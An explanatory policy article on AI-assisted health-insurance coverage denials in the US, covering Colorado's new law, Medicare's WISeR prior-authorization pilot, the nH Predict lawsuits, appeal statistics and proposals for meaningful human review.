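Colorado's legislation covers many industries. The state passed its AI Act in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower statute, SB 26-189, which is due to take effect in January 2027. When an automated tool materially influences an unfavourable decision, people will be able to get an explanation, correct wrong data and ask for human review where that is commercially reasonable. Companies could resist requests for review by arguing that it is not commercially reasonable.

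State laws like California's also do not apply to many patients. Federal law largely blocks states from regulating health plans in which employers pay their workers' medical bills themselves, and most Americans with coverage through a job are in such plans. Federal law also governs Medicare, including the private Medicare Advantage plans that now cover more than half of its enrollees. Separate federal rules require these private plans to consider each patient's circumstances and have a clinician review medical-necessity denials.

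The focus on insurers matches where the disputes are. Mansi and Riedl (2025), in *Implications of Current Litigation on the Design of AI Tools*, examined 31 American lawsuits and reported harms involving AI in patient care. Twelve were lawsuits, and in 11 of those an insurer, a state agency or another body outside the consulting room had used a tool to override clinical decisions. No case was against a physician for a decision made with AI. Databases of lawsuits leave out harms that patients never discover, such as a diagnosis that software made worse. But patients receive a letter when an insurer denies coverage, so denials are a good test of whether rights to review work.

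### How Medicare's WISeR pilot works

Traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to Medicare Advantage, has rarely required *prior authorization*, an insurer's approval before treatment. In January 2026, the government began requiring it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington for certain services, including steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. Private technology companies review the requests with the help of AI. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, is scheduled to run until the end of 2031.

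CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the procedure:

1. The doctor sends a request, and the company checks it against Medicare's coverage rules. It should answer within three days, or two if delay could endanger the patient.
2. Before denying a request on those rules, the company must have a clinician confirm that the treatment doesn't meet them.
3. After a denial, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask to speak to a clinician with expertise in the condition.
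4. To use Medicare's ordinary appeal system, the doctor must treat the patient anyway and send in the bill. Medicare then denies the claim, and the appeal can begin.

A doctor can also skip the request and treat the patient, but the company then reviews the bill before Medicare pays.

Step 4 makes the right to appeal nearly useless to a patient who is waiting for treatment. There is no claim to appeal unless the doctor or the patient first risks paying for the procedure. Resubmission is more practical, but it returns the case to the company that denied it.

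That company has a financial interest in the answer. It earns nothing for approving a request. For a denial that stands, it can earn 25% of what Medicare would typically have spent, after a discount for denials that would have happened anyway. If a treatment typically costs Medicare $1,000 and the discount is 10%, the fee is:

$1,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 = $225

The company loses the fee if it approves a resubmission within 120 days or the patient's side wins an appeal. This is a useful protection, but a reversed denial leaves the company no worse off than an immediate approval, apart from the cost of the extra review. CMS also adjusts the fee for quality, including speed and accuracy. According to EFF, a digital-rights group that sued for the pilot's records, a low score reduces payment by only 5% to 10%. In this example, even the worst score would leave the company with about $202.

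Medicare pays the contractors that normally process its claims for the cost of their reviews, so they don't earn more by denying treatment. Paying WISeR's companies the same way would remove their reward for denials. Medicare would still save money whenever a reviewer correctly turned down a wasteful treatment.

### What happened in WISeR's first year

Companies began missing the deadlines almost at once. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes warning letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. Genzeon, in New Jersey, had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days. Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. The companies that replied mostly blamed a rushed start and said they had fixed the problems.

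One request had gone unanswered for 83 days, according to EFF. In Ohio, Innovaccer warned CMS before the launch that its software wasn't ready and that it would approve everything automatically until the software was ready. At the University of Washington's hospitals, urgent approvals that used to take one day were taking 15 to 20 by April, according to the *WISeR Snapshot Report* from Sen. Cantwell's office. Cantwell opposes the pilot, but the delays fit what CMS was telling the companies.

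The figures on denials are incomplete. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, denied more than it approved. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* cites a Washington Post report that the company in charge of reviews in Texas initially approved about 62% of requests, and that approvals rose to 84% after physicians reviewed the rest. Physicians therefore approved about 58% of the requests that hadn't passed at first (22 of every 38). Without their review, many more patients would have gone without treatment that a physician considered justified.

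*AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states* (Knowles, 2026) reports that Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, was denied a steroid injection three times and learned only at the third denial that AI was involved. He was outraged that there wasn't "even another person at the other end". Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have been involved in any denial on medical grounds. Magnuson had no way to tell whether the rule had been broken or a clinician had been involved without his knowledge.

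The pilot has also reduced the amount of care. Brown University's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) describes a study comparing health records in the six states with trends elsewhere. In the first six months, patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other listed treatments. The gap was largest in the first three months, which suggests that start-up problems caused some of it. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Some of it may never have reached a reviewer, because doctors who expect a dispute may stop requesting approval, leaving their patients with no denial to appeal.

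In May, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, concluded that the notice launching WISeR effectively gave the companies authority over certain claims, and that CMS should have sent it to Congress first. In July, the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a repeal. A stopgap spending law that left the pilot running expires on 11 December 2026, so opponents could try to halt the pilot in the next spending bill. They will have little official data to use. In a June letter, Rep. DelBene's office (2026) complained that CMS hadn't published comprehensive figures on the pilot and asked for its appeal rates.

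### The nH Predict lawsuits

The best-known lawsuit over an insurer's use of AI concerns nH Predict, the program that estimates nursing-care needs. Gene Lokken was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. According to the complaint, his Medicare Advantage insurer, UnitedHealth, stopped paying for his nursing-home care while he was still very weak, and his family then paid for it for about a year, until he died. His estate and other patients sued in November 2023. They allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors. UnitedHealth denies this. Humana, which also used the tool, faces a similar suit.

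In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims continue. Those claims are based on the company's own policy documents, which told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, according to the Becker's article *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. The patients' legal claim to a human decision therefore depends on a promise in the insurer's documents, which the company could reword next year.

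UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians for the patients named in the suit. The judge refused, and in March 2026 the court ordered the company to hand over a broad range of documents about its AI-driven claims process, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. Those documents could show how often staff departed from the algorithm's estimate, which no patient could find out alone.

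No court has yet decided whether the allegations are true. The *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that in August 2026, nearly three years after the suit began, the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a late defence. A lawsuit may compensate families and change how an insurer behaves, but it can't get a patient another week of nursing care when she needs it.

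### How few patients appeal

Appealing to the insurer is much faster, and patients who appeal often win. Medicare Advantage patients or their doctors appealed only 11.5% of prior authorization denials in 2024, but 80.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* from KFF, a health policy research organisation.

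The inspector general of the US health department has looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026) summarises the results. KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2023* covers plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act (ACA). The last column is the share of denials that patients appealed multiplied by the share of appeals that succeeded.

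| Type of care | Denials appealed | Appeals that succeeded | All denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage, all requests | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Nursing-facility stays | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 36% | 36% | 13% |
| ACA marketplace claims | Under 1% | 44% | Under 0.5% |

At least four out of five denials in every row stand, however often appeals succeed. Successful appeals also take time. For the three kinds of post-hospital care, an initial denial delayed the patient's move by five to six days on average, and many patients pay a daily charge for the hospital bed while they wait.

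The inspector general's report on nursing facilities covered 19 companies with 29.3 million members, according to PALTmed's *OIG report finds Medicare Advantage plans overturned 95 appealed SNF admission denials* (2026). The companies' denial rates ranged from 0.4% to 23%. Differences in how sick their members were would not easily explain that range. DistilINFO, a trade news site, reports that naviHealth handled about half of the requests and denied 14% of them, and that insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal.

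The 97% figure covers requests to enter a nursing facility, while the lawsuit is mainly about when insurers stop paying for a stay. The figure is a good reason to distrust naviHealth's denials of admission, but it is weak evidence against nH Predict because it doesn't show how many of those denials an algorithm influenced.

Newer data cover more kinds of insurance. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) analysed figures for 2025 that federal rules required insurers to publish for the first time:

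| Insurance | Standard requests denied | Appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% |
| ACA marketplace | 18% | 43% |

The 67% figure covers only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so it doesn't mean that Medicare Advantage appeals have become harder to win since 2024. Even those insurers differed widely, with Centene reversing more than 90% of the denials that patients appealed and Kaiser Permanente reversing 40%.

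The law may explain part of the difference between the three kinds of insurance. If a Medicare Advantage insurer rejects an appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Patients with the other two kinds have to request an outside review themselves, and hardly any do. In 2023, people with marketplace plans requested one for only 3% of their failed appeals, about 5,000 cases. The inspector general has suggested that the prospect of automatic outside review makes Medicare Advantage insurers look at appeals more carefully.

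### What success rates do and don't show

The Lokken complaint claims that nH Predict has an error rate above 90%, because patients who appealed its denials won more than 90% of the time. But the success rate on appeal doesn't establish the error rate across all denials. In the nursing-facility figures, patients appealed 180 of every 1,000 denials and won 171 of those appeals, or 95%. Nobody reviewed the other 820 denials. Assuming every appeal was decided correctly, the insurers' error rate could be anywhere from 17% (171 denials), if all the unappealed denials were correct, to 99% (991 denials), if all of them were mistaken.

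People are more likely to appeal if they have a strong case, a determined doctor, or a relative who can spend hours on the phone. The tendency for strong cases to be appealed would make unappealed denials more defensible than appealed ones. In the three kinds of care after hospital, appeals succeeded least often where patients appealed most often. This is consistent with extra appeals bringing in weaker cases, but three figures for very different patients are weak evidence. But the patients least able to appeal include the sickest and the most confused, and their cases may be excellent.

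A reversal also doesn't always mean the insurer made a mistake. The doctor may have left a test result out of the first request and sent it with the appeal. KFF adds that a Medicare Advantage insurer may reverse a denial to avoid independent review, because losing there hurts its public quality rating. An insurer that knows few patients appeal can deny freely and reverse the denials that are appealed. The 95% reversal rate could therefore come from careless denials, missing paperwork or a deliberate strategy.

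Measuring the error rate requires a random sample of all denials, including those that nobody appealed. For a 2022 report, the inspector general examined such a sample of 250 prior authorization denials, which large Medicare Advantage insurers had issued in one week of 2019. An estimated 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below the success rate on appeal, and probably much closer to how often insurers wrongly refuse care. But 13% of the roughly four million denials in 2024 would still be over 500,000, more than the total number of appeals that year.

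### Features that make human review effective

A legal right to human review achieves little if the reviewer merely approves what the software produced. In 2023 ProPublica reported that licensed physicians at the insurer Cigna had formally denied more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, with the help of a program that flagged mismatches between tests and diagnoses. Cigna replied that the program didn't use AI and was a simple sorting tool for routine, low-cost tests that patients had already had.

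At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours. Spending ten minutes on each would take 50,000 hours, or the full-time work of about 150 doctors for the same two months. No insurer will pay for that willingly. The sensible way to save money is to let software approve requests on its own and keep the doctors' time for possible denials, which is roughly what California's law allows. Reviewers could easily evade a minimum time per case by leaving a file open. Regulators would learn more from the median time each reviewer spends on a denial and how often she disagrees with the software, since a reviewer who takes seconds and never disagrees isn't reviewing the cases.

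Denial letters should also name the reviewer. If Magnuson's letters had identified the clinician, given her specialty and listed the records she had read, he would have known that a person was responsible, and his doctor would have known whom to call. The reviewer needs the authority to approve the treatment immediately and no financial stake in refusing it. A reviewer on appeal should have taken no part in the first decision. Merely adding a person doesn't reassure the public. Heath (2026) reports in *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* that respondents to a Pew survey were uncomfortable with AI judging insurance claims even with a human involved.

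Decision deadlines matter most when treatment is scheduled for a particular date. Ruth is 62, too young for Medicare in most cases, so suppose she has a marketplace plan. Her insurer could take up to 15 days to refuse the repeat scan and 30 more to reject her appeal, and an outside reviewer could then take another 45. Even if she appealed the day she received each denial, the process could take 90 days, about as long as she has before the scan is due. Insurers usually decide much faster, in about a day at the median. Since January 2026, Medicare Advantage and Medicaid insurers have had to answer urgent requests within 72 hours and others within seven days, and give a specific reason for any denial.

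WISeR shows that companies will miss a deadline if missing it has no consequences. A missed deadline could count as an approval, which Innovaccer's patients got by accident. Some companies would respond by denying all pending requests on the last day, so the rule would also need a penalty for denials that reviewers later reverse.

Whether a patient can afford to appeal often depends on whether coverage continues during the appeal. In Medicaid, a patient whose insurer cuts off treatment it had already approved can usually keep receiving it until the appeal is over if she asks in time, although some states can bill her if she loses. A Medicare Advantage patient in a nursing home can make a fast appeal to an outside reviewer, but if she stays and loses, she must pay for the days after her coverage ended. Many families will take the patient home rather than risk owing thousands of dollars. The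 Medicaid rule is better for anyone already in treatment. Applying it to Medicare Advantage would cost insurers more, since some patients would appeal just to extend a stay, but fast decisions would limit that cost.

Continuing care doesn't help patients who haven't started treatment. For WISeR patients, the equivalent protection would be an appeal to an outside reviewer before treatment, so that nobody has to start treatment without knowing whether it will be covered.

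Published reversal rates would show whether these protections work, but the current figures leave out too much. Insurers must report percentages but not the number of requests or appeals, so a success rate of 0% could mean that every appeal failed or that nobody appealed. The percentages also combine all medical services, so the average denial rate of 12% hides a rate of 65% for long-term care hospitals. CMS expects to require figures by type of service from 2027. Those figures should include how many denials patients appealed and whether software had recommended the denial. Regulators should then re-examine a random sample of the denials that nobody appealed, because appeal rates can't show what happened to those patients.
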